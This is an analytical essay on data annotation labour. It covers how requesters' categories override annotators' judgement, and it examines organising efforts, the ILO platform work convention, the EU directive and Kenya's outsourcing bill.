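*Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (Miceli, Schuessler and Yang, 2020) reports on a 2019 study of two annotation companies that included 24 interviews. One company, in Buenos Aires, had about 200 data workers, mostly young people from very poor neighbourhoods, and paid them the legal minimum of $1.70 an hour. The other, in Sofia, used around 60 freelancers, nearly all refugees from the Middle East, and paid them by the picture.

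The Sofia team labelled faces for a Bulgarian company developing facial recognition for phones. The client emailed them instructions to mark each face as male or female, choose an age band, and pick an ethnicity from Caucasian, Chinese, Indian, Japanese, Korean, Latino and Afroamerican. The list had no separate entry for people from the Middle East, where most of the labellers came from, and it used an American term for black people even though the client was in Bulgaria.

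A large local company once asked annotators in Buenos Aires to count the vehicles entering a petrol station and, unusually, let them choose the categories. They started with cars, buses, trucks, motorcycles and vans, then argued about whether ambulances needed their own category. Several worried that they did not know what the client expected. The analyst in charge of quality said they tried to see the task from the client's point of view, and one reviewer said the team wasn't used to such ambiguity. Miceli and colleagues conclude that the annotators were asking "what would the client want?" instead of what the data contained.

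They call this imposition, because the client's categories determine the label whatever the annotator thinks. Miceli and Posada then looked for imposition in 210 instruction documents, mostly from platforms that recruit in Venezuela. The later study also draws on the Buenos Aires company and some of the same interviews, so the two studies are not independent. Their Bulgarian interviewees were managers and engineers, not annotators.

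Many instructions assumed the reader lived in the United States. A "foreign language" was any language except English, and the examples of a "mail truck" all came from the US Postal Service. In one task, workers had to sort faces into White, African American, Latinx or Hispanic, Asian, Indian and Ambiguous, which left no obvious place for the many Venezuelans who are both white and Latin American. Hate speech rules were based on the groups that American law protects, so they didn't cover caste or economic class.

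Some instructions conflicted with an annotator's own reading of the content. Gonzalo, a Venezuelan who labelled hateful posts, said that the requester would not count "kick the latinos out" as hateful, although a Latin American would. On the same platform, the instructions for a task about racism told workers not to count antisemitic images like those Miceli and Posada saw there.

The software then made it difficult to depart from these rules. Annotators chose labels from a fixed menu and generally couldn't add their own. The platforms mixed already labelled items into the tasks and gave people the same item twice to see whether they answered consistently. Workers' accounts and earlier research on Mechanical Turk suggest that the platforms also treated the most common answer as the correct one. The two annotators in Lagos who took offence at the joke would then be outvoted and lose some of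 their accuracy score. They would have good reason to think harder next time about how other people will answer. The guides that Venezuelan workers' groups wrote also helped members stay close to the majority.

One set of instructions told workers that the requester valued their individual opinions, then warned that anyone who gave low-quality answers would lose access and go unpaid.

Miceli, Posada and Yang (2021), in *Studying Up Machine Learning Data*, argue on this basis that researchers should worry less about annotators' biases and more about power. "Studying up" is an anthropological term for studying people with power instead of those without it. Removing prejudice from Venezuelan workers' labels will achieve little if the prejudice is in the instructions they had to follow. This argument is persuasive for race categories and hate speech, but it matters much less for drawing boxes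 round parked cars, where a requester's definition is usually a convention that everyone has to share.

### Fear, deference or agreement

Munir and colleagues go beyond the claim that the requester's rules prevail and describe "performative alignment", in which the threat of non-payment leads workers in poorer countries to suppress their own view and guess what the requester wants. Their evidence for this claim about motives is three interview or field studies: one by Miceli and Posada, one of Indian annotators by Wang and colleagues, and one of low-income women in India who did crowd work. Posada and Wang are also among the eight people who wrote the review, which summarizes existing accounts and does not measure how often workers hide their opinions.

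The fieldwork suggests that annotators also defer for other reasons. The Buenos Aires staff had a salary, so a wrong label did not cost them that day's pay, yet they followed the client as faithfully as the freelancers did. The reviewer had been certain about a label until the client corrected it, and she then concluded that she "had been wrong all along". The founder of the Sofia company said its staff usually obeyed because the client's interpretation was the one that made sense. Annotators seldom knew what the product was for, while the client did. Several annotators also found the work easier when the rules were clear.

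Annotators may also agree with the categories. Ali, who managed the face project in Sofia, seemed surprised that anyone might find ages and ethnicities hard to judge from a photograph, and said nobody on his team had asked him about it. In most cases the annotators at both companies thought the labels were self-evident.

Miceli and colleagues don't see this as a point against them. They use the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's idea of symbolic power, the ability to impose a way of sorting the world that seems natural even to the people it is imposed on. Bourdieu may be right about how categories become established, but used this way, his theory is very hard to refute, because annotators' objections and their agreement both count as evidence of imposition. Researchers could check by asking annotators to sort the faces themselves before seeing the client's list. If their categories were close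 to the client's, it would be odd to say that the client had imposed its list, at least in the sense that matters for a labour dispute.

Workers may also fear rejection even if requesters seldom refuse to pay. Rejections were rare on Mechanical Turk, probably in part because workers gave up tasks they thought might be rejected. Their real opinions on those doubtful cases will be missing from the data.

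### Why better recruitment or better pay won't do it alone

Suppose that half of the people in Lagos who find the joke offensive say it isn't, because they expect the requester to disagree with them. The share who call it offensive falls from 70% to 35%. The chance that most of a panel of five Lagos annotators call it offensive then drops from 84% to 24%, so the panel would give the answer typical of Berlin about three times out of four. The requester could then conclude from the dataset that Nigerians and Germans have much the same sense of humour, despite having paid for a diverse group of annotators.

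Higher pay wouldn't necessarily make annotators more willing to disagree. If the requester doubled the rate but still refused to pay for answers that differed from the expected one, annotators would have more to lose by being honest. They need a guarantee that they will be paid even when their opinions are unpopular.

Better pay doesn't make the sample representative either. Most of the Egyptian platform workers surveyed were men, and most had degrees, so their labels would be a poor guide to what Egyptians think. Higher rates might just attract more young male graduates. Munir and colleagues cite an estimate that about 60% of potential contributors in emerging economies have only a smartphone, on which most annotation tasks don't work. In the Mumbai experiment, letting women work from home brought far more of them into paid work than a higher wage did. Recruiting a fair cross-section may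 depend more on whether people can work from home or on a phone than on how much they are paid.

### An experiment that could separate the two

A researcher could ask annotators in Lagos and Berlin for their own opinions of the same jokes and randomly assign each person one of two contracts. The first would pay a fixed amount whatever they answered. Under the second, which would resemble ordinary platform terms, they could lose money and future tasks if their answers differed from the requester's. The instructions would be identical, so any difference between the two groups in the same city would come from the contract. The table gives possible results for the share of people who call a joke offensive, again with invented numbers.

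| Lagos, fixed payment | Lagos, platform terms | Berlin, fixed payment | Berlin, platform terms | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 20% | 20% | The cities differ, and the threat to pay changes nothing |
| 70% | 35% | 20% | 20% | The cities differ, and the threat hides it by silencing people in Lagos |
| 70% | 35% | 20% | 10% | The threat silences half of those who object in both cities |

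The middle row would best support Smart and colleagues' argument, because it would show that poorer annotators give way where richer ones don't. The last row would suggest that the platforms' terms matter more than poverty, which would fit the experience of American data workers, who face many of the same rules as Kenyans. Detecting a 15-point effect of the contract within one city would take about 180 people on each contract. Showing that the effect was 15 points larger in Lagos than in Berlin would take roughly 1,400 people altogether, a modest number for the companies that buy this work.

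The hardest part would be making both contracts believable. Someone who has lost an account without explanation might not trust a promise of fixed payment, and would keep guessing which answers were wanted. Researchers would also have to be willing to dock people's pay for their opinions, or to let them think this might happen and then pay them in full, which an ethics committee might not like.

None of the studies described here included this experiment. DICES and D3CODE compared countries without testing different terms of payment, and Miceli and her co-authors observed the terms without changing them. The closest is a 2011 study in which Aaron Shaw, John Horton and Daniel Chen randomly assigned Mechanical Turk workers to different incentives for analysing a website's content. Workers were more accurate when the researchers asked them to think about their peers' answers and tied money to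 doing so. Workers in India did worse than Americans under every incentive. Since the task had correct answers, the results are weak evidence about opinions, but they show that incentives of this kind can change what people submit.

### Do the requester's categories win?

The labels test was whether the requester's definitions override the annotator's judgement when the two conflict. The instruction documents and interviews strongly suggest that they do. A 2022 experiment by Paul Röttger and colleagues shows that detailed instructions can greatly increase agreement even without an unusual threat. Three groups of 20 annotators labelled the same 200 posts for hate speech. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement, the group that followed its own beliefs scored 0.20, while the group with detailed guidelines scored 0.78. A short definition alone did not improve agreement.

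That result also means the cross-country studies can't show whether cultural differences survive strict commercial instructions. DICES asked people what they themselves perceived as unsafe, so it was likely to find disagreement. A requester who sends out thirty pages of rules is trying to eliminate disagreement and will probably largely succeed.

Conflicts between annotators and requesters may be uncommon, since most of the annotators in Buenos Aires and Sofia thought the labels were obvious. It is also unclear whether requesters prevail because annotators are poor, since any buyer of labels, even from a radiologist, will want them to follow a specification. Mercor's experts write their own standards, but that reflects their expertise more than their bargaining power.

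Poverty and insecure contracts matter more when the specification is wrong. In Buenos Aires, an annotator with a doubt could ask a reviewer, who asked the team leader, who could pass it up to the client. On the Venezuelan platforms, asking questions was risky. One set of instructions for labelling street scenes had to be updated because it did not properly cover people lying on benches or on the ground. Annotators who saw people sleeping in the street might have noticed the gap immediately, but the platform gave them no way to suggest another label.

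## What happened when people tried to change the conditions

The annotators who could not suggest a better label for people asleep in the street had nobody to ask. Those who want better pay or longer contracts can usually ask a team leader or a vendor's manager, but that person often can't agree without the client's approval. Workers, governments and a few buyers have tried to change these conditions. Most of these attempts are recent and few people have measured the results, so they are mainly useful as evidence of whose agreement a change needs.

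### Bargaining with a subcontractor

In August 2024, German and Kenyan content moderators held a workshop in Nairobi. The Germans, from Essen, had negotiated screen breaks and special glasses to reduce eye strain. Joan Kinyua, in *Organizing Across Borders*, writes that she and the other Kenyan data labellers there were in awe of this. German law had helped, because employees in Germany can elect a works council, and employers need its agreement on many health measures. Breaks and glasses are also cheap enough for a subcontractor to grant without asking its client for more money.

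Kenyan employers have to recognise a union only if a simple majority of the eligible staff belong to it. A majority is hard to reach when contracts last one or three months, and the rule does not help platform contractors. In May 2023, more than 150 people who had worked on Facebook, TikTok and ChatGPT for outsourcing firms voted to form the African Content Moderators Union. The outsourcing firms depended on their clients for work, and one client, Meta, denied being the workers' employer. The union has helped researchers map the industry, but no outsourcing firm is publicly known to have signed a collective agreement with it.

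Kinyua and her colleagues chose a looser form, an association open to workers from any company. The Data Labelers Association launched in February 2025 and gained 339 members in its first week, according to Computer Weekly's *Kenyan AI workers form Data Labelers Association*. By June 2026 it had 1,100 members, according to WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026). It offers legal help, training and mental health workshops, and Kinyua has helped write a model contract and a voluntary code of conduct for the industry. Many workers sign strict confidentiality agreements, which make it harder to organise. The association wants to end these agreements, according to 404 Media's *'AI Is African Intelligence'*.

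The association and its survey partner report that the vendor CloudFactory now offers three- and six-month contracts on new projects. This is the association's most concrete result so far, though six months is still a short contract. Kinyua writes that visibility doesn't automatically bring structural change, and that the founders underestimated how much money and staff they would need after the launch.

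American workers had a clearer win in January 2023, when people who rated Google's search results for Appen got a rise to between $14 and $14.50 an hour, from as little as $10, after a campaign with the Alphabet Workers Union. They directed the campaign at Google, although Appen paid them. About a year later Google ended its contract with Appen. Google said it was adjusting its suppliers to be more efficient, which may well be true, but the sequence shows that a rise from a vendor is worth little if the client can leave.

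Workers can sometimes gain without anyone else's agreement. On Mechanical Turk, they used the website Turkopticon to rate requesters. Alan Benson, Aaron Sojourner and Akhmed Umyarov tested the ratings by doing tasks for requesters with good and bad reputations. The effective hourly wage was 40% higher with the well-rated requesters, who also attracted workers faster. Turkopticon helped workers choose among the tasks on offer based on pay, but they still had no say in setting it.

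### A treaty on platform work

On 12 June 2026 the ILO's annual conference adopted Convention No. 193, the first international treaty on platform work, by 406 votes to 8 with 36 abstentions. Each country has four votes, two for the government and one each for employers and workers. The government of the United States, home to the largest requesters of annotation work, voted against the treaty. India, one of the largest suppliers of annotators, abstained according to Bot Populi, though Bot Populi's list of abstentions conflicts with that of Human Rights Watch (2026) over Australia.

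The ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) covers online work as well as deliveries and taxi rides, whether or not the worker is legally an employee. Human Rights Watch lists data labelling among the jobs the convention covers. It addresses many of annotators' complaints, but with qualifications.

| Complaint | What governments must ensure | Room left in the text |
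|---|---|---|
| Pay below the minimum wage | Employees get at least the minimum | For the self-employed, governments need only consider it |
| Rejected tasks | Platforms pay in full whatever they owe | A contract may say they owe nothing for a rejected task |
| False self-employment | Classification follows mainly the facts of the work | Real self-employment stays lawful |
| Closed accounts | A written explanation and a review on request, with "appropriate human involvement" | Covers decisions that automated systems generate |
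| Hidden scoring | Platforms disclose automated systems and how far they affect the work | Governments must also protect commercial secrets |

Lawyers already disagree about what the review of closed accounts requires. De Stefano (2026), who assisted the workers' side in the negotiations, argues in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)* that a person must be able to examine the facts and reverse the decision. Bot Populi warns that on a narrow reading a person could just approve what the software decided. The records of the negotiations won't do much to settle the question, because the spokespersons for employers and workers agreed on this article in private. De Stefano notes that they also privately settled the articles on responsible use of automated systems and account closures, and the clause on minimum pay for the self-employed. Governments had little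 chance to comment on the parts of the treaty that matter most to annotators.

The wage rule would help some workers much more than others, and would do almost nothing in Venezuela, where the legal minimum is nearly worthless. WageIndicator and the association surveyed 57 Kenyan data workers and found that 94% of the women and 72% of the men already earned at least the minimum wage for similar jobs. None of the women and only about two in ten men earned what WageIndicator calls a living tariff, which includes costs such as internet access and insurance. The sample was small and made up of volunteers surveyed during mass redundancies, so the percentages are imprecise, but they suggest that the legal minimum is too low to solve the problem.

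The treaty binds only countries that ratify it, and it comes into force a year after the second ratification, so it could not have bound any country before June 2027. In September 2026, union leaders in Mauritius were still lobbying their labour minister to ratify it, according to BWI's *Mauritius*. The conference also ran out of time to finish a recommendation with more detailed guidance.

### Does the treaty cover an annotation office?

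The Convention defines a digital labour platform as an organisation that uses automated decision-making systems to organise or facilitate work for clients. The definition probably doesn't cover Data Futures, the Indian firm where team leaders read hourly figures from a shared spreadsheet, because people made the decisions there. Sama's case is less clear, because its software classed each minute as productive or idle but supervisors decided what to do about it.

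Annotators employed by a vendor have a better claim to coverage under the Convention if they work on a client's own platform. For example, Appen and Clickworker supply workers who do tasks on Microsoft's internal platform. The Convention calls such vendors intermediaries, and governments must decide how to divide duties between them and the platform. An annotator could therefore be covered in one job but not the next while working for the same employer. Wolters Kluwer's *Same Algorithm, Different Rights?* considers whether the rules on automated management could serve as a benchmark for other workplaces, since the risks are not unique to platforms.

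Ordinary labour law already covers employees in such offices, but not platform contractors. The employees have no claim on the client, however, and the Convention gives them one only if the client counts as a platform.

### The European directive

The EU's Platform Work Directive is stricter in several ways. If the facts indicate that a platform directs and controls someone's work, the law presumes that the person is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. Only a human may decide to suspend or close an account. Platforms may not collect data about people while they are not working or offering to work, which could matter to the Europeans who have complained about tracking on Outlier. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, so the courts have had no time to apply those laws to annotation.

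The EU's Platform Work Directive protects people who work in the EU, wherever the platform has its headquarters. An Outlier contributor in the Netherlands could use it against the American company, but someone in Kenya who labels data for a French company is not covered. Platforms might respond by recruiting fewer Europeans, though they can't easily replace native Dutch speakers with cheaper workers elsewhere. An employment contract may not raise hourly pay much, since American data workers who were part-time employees earned less per hour than contractors. Its main benefits would probably be pay for waiting time, sick leave and notice of dismissal.

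### Kenya decides whom workers can sue

In September 2024 Kenya's Court of Appeal confirmed that moderators could sue Meta in Kenya. Less than two months later Aaron Cheruiyot, the Senate majority leader, introduced *The Business Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2024* (Parliament of Kenya, 2024). Its clauses on outsourcing make the outsourcing company responsible for any claim an employee brings under the employment contract, and bar it from arguing that somebody else benefited from the work.

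SOMO's *Kenya* concludes that under the bill workers could still sue Sama but not Meta, although the bill never states that a client is immune. It defines an employer as someone who has entered into a contract of service, which is close to the definition already in Kenyan law, so judges could still find that Meta was the real employer. But a clause making the outsourcing company the responsible party would give Meta's lawyers a strong argument, and the politicians behind the bill presented it as protection for companies. President Ruto told a town hall meeting in December 2024 that Sama had been about to move most of its operations to Uganda. "Now I can report to you that we have changed the law," he said, although Parliament had not passed the bill.

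Cheruiyot defended the bill as a set of changes industry had requested to make Kenya more attractive to investors, according to Kenyans.co.ke. Meta has denied advocating for it. Workers sent the Senate four memoranda proposing changes, and Nation's *Kenyan draft law sparks outrage for shielding tech companies from lawsuits* (2025) reports that senators adopted none of them before passing the bill in August 2025. In June 2026 the High Court dismissed a challenge by 36 digital workers as premature because the bill was not yet law. *How a new bill could deny gig workers employee protections* (Kipruto, 2026) reports that the bill was at its second reading in the National Assembly in July.

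The bill also offers workers some protections. Kimani Ichung'wah, the majority leader in the National Assembly, says in allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026) that it would recognise remote outsourcing staff as employees. A firm could no longer escape a claim by blaming its client, and it would have to make sure that staff had the equipment they needed. However, these protections help only if the outsourcing company can pay. Sama, the firm that Ruto said he was protecting, announced its liquidation in November 2026. A law that made client and vendor jointly liable would let workers claim from the client when the vendor fails, and would give the client a reason to check how the vendor treats its workers.

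### Buyers' rules and other ways to run annotation

Some buyers have set standards for themselves. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include large AI companies, published guidelines in 2021 for requesters who order annotation. The guidelines recommend paying at least the local living wage, testing a task on a small group first, and giving workers a way to ask questions. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, adopted them and helped publish an account of how it did so, but the account doesn't measure whether annotators earned more. As the OpenAI contract with Sama showed, paying a vendor more may not raise its workers' pay.

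The British platform Prolific is one of the few buyers or platforms to set a single minimum rate across countries. It has long required researchers to pay participants at least $8 an hour. For most of its history, though, Prolific recruited mainly in richer countries, so the minimum did little for people in Kenya or India. Low pay helps attract buyers to those countries, and a single worldwide rate would remove that advantage.

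Karya, the Indian vendor that let women work from home on their phones, tried to raise pay in a poor country. It paid at least $5 an hour, many times the local minimum wage, and promised workers a share of the proceeds whenever it resold data they had produced. By the middle of 2023 it had paid out about $800,000 to some 30,000 people, according to TIME. That is about $27 each, or a little over five hours' work at $5 an hour. The hourly pay was good, but the work didn't provide a livelihood because Karya spread a small amount of it over many people. Workers earn from resales only if a second buyer wants the dataset. As a non-profit that set its own terms, Karya had no investors to persuade, but it still needed clients willing to pay more than they had to.

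Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, kept control of the data it collected. In 2018 about 2,500 people recorded some 300 hours of Māori speech for it in ten days, and it used the recordings to build its own speech recognition instead of selling them to a technology company. The project is a good example of people choosing their own categories, but the contributors were volunteers who wanted their language to survive, so it is a poor guide to how a commercial vendor could pay its staff.

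*Documenting Data Production Processes* (2022), by Milagros Miceli, Tianling Yang and colleagues, reports on five design workshops with the companies in Buenos Aires and Bulgaria where Miceli had earlier studied how clients impose labels. Over two and a half years, workers helped to design documents that would accompany each project and record its purpose and the reasons for changes to the instructions. These documents could let annotators' doubts reach the client, but only if both the vendor and the client agreed to use them. The study did not measure how often labels changed or whether workers' pay did.

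### If Kenya raises its standards and Uganda doesn't

Mercy Mutemi, the lawyer who represents the Nairobi moderators, told SOMO that Meta's behaviour is a way of telling governments "if you dare to hold us accountable, we will just move". Ruto, on the opposing side, made much the same prediction. If both are right, a Kenyan law meant to help annotators could leave them without jobs, and women like those who benefited most in the Nairobi trial would be among the worst affected.

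The case for common standards starts from the same fear. Suppose a client has 2,000 jobs to place and always chooses the country with weaker protection, splitting the jobs evenly if the rules are equal. If Kenya and Uganda both protect workers, each gets 1,000 protected jobs. If only Kenya does, Uganda gets all 2,000. Kenya then weakens its rules to win back its share, and both end up with 1,000 unprotected jobs. Each government has acted sensibly, but neither has gained any jobs. A treaty could prevent this, but only if the countries competing for the work ratify it together, because a country that stays out can gain jobs by offering weaker protection. The client may also buy less work at the higher standard or have an AI model do it, and a treaty between governments would not remove competition from AI.

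Since 2017, France has required its largest companies to publish and carry out plans to prevent serious abuses by their subcontractors, including those abroad. The duty falls on the buyer, so it still applies if the work moves from Nairobi to Accra. The law places no such duty on American requesters outside its scope.

Kenya's taxi drivers show how much a company's threat to leave matters. SOMO describes how Uber, which was taking a 25% commission, and its competitor Bolt fought a plan to cap commissions at 15%. The final rules in 2022 set the cap at 18%. Uber went to court, drivers went on strike, and the company dropped its case. The drivers' union now accuses both companies of charging more than the cap. Uber can't serve Nairobi's passengers from another country, but annotation work can be moved abroad, so annotators in the same city, under the same government, don't have the protection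 that drivers have.

### What the departures prove

In 2023, after a lawsuit, Meta's moderation work moved from Sama to Majorel, which was also in Nairobi and subject to the same courts. The move is usually cited as an example of a client punishing a country for holding it to account, but it looks more like a change of vendor than an attempt to escape Kenyan law. The work later moved to Ghana, where lawyers were soon preparing claims for moderators too. In 2026 Meta also ended its remaining contract with Sama, and more than a thousand people lost their jobs.

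Clients have also left places where nobody had raised standards. In March 2024 Scale AI shut Remotasks to workers in several countries, including Kenya, Nigeria and Pakistan, without explaining why. It had earlier shifted its attention away from Venezuela, where workers hadn't managed to organise even a strike. In 2025 the vendor Telus dismissed about 2,000 moderators in Barcelona after Meta ended a contract there. Clients drop vendors because they need less work done, find a cheaper supplier, automate the task or change their policy, and they rarely give the reason.

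The departures show that clients can leave quickly and at little cost, which strongly supports the control test. It is unclear whether better conditions caused any particular departure. To find out, researchers would need monthly employment figures from vendors in Kenya and similar countries before and after the court rulings, but vendors don't publish them.

Wages alone seem an unlikely reason. Paying 1,100 people an extra dollar an hour, at 2,340 hours each per year, would cost about $2.6 million and roughly double the pay of an entry-level worker at Sama. Meta took in that much revenue about every eight minutes in 2024. A purchasing manager may still prefer the cheaper of two bids, whatever the company can afford. Legal liability and bad publicity are probably bigger worries for a company of Meta's size, and Kenya's bill tries to reduce both.

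The best measured comparison comes from clothing factories. Ann Harrison and Jason Scorse studied Indonesia in the 1990s, when the minimum wage rose sharply and activists campaigned against factories that supplied brands such as Nike. Real wages for unskilled workers at the targeted plants rose by about half. The higher minimum wage reduced unskilled employment, but the campaigns did not, because surviving plants hired enough people to offset the closures. If annotation worked the same way, pressure on particular buyers would put fewer jobs at risk than raising the legal minimum in one country. But annotation is easier to move than factory work, since the client has no machines to ship and can train a new team in a few weeks.
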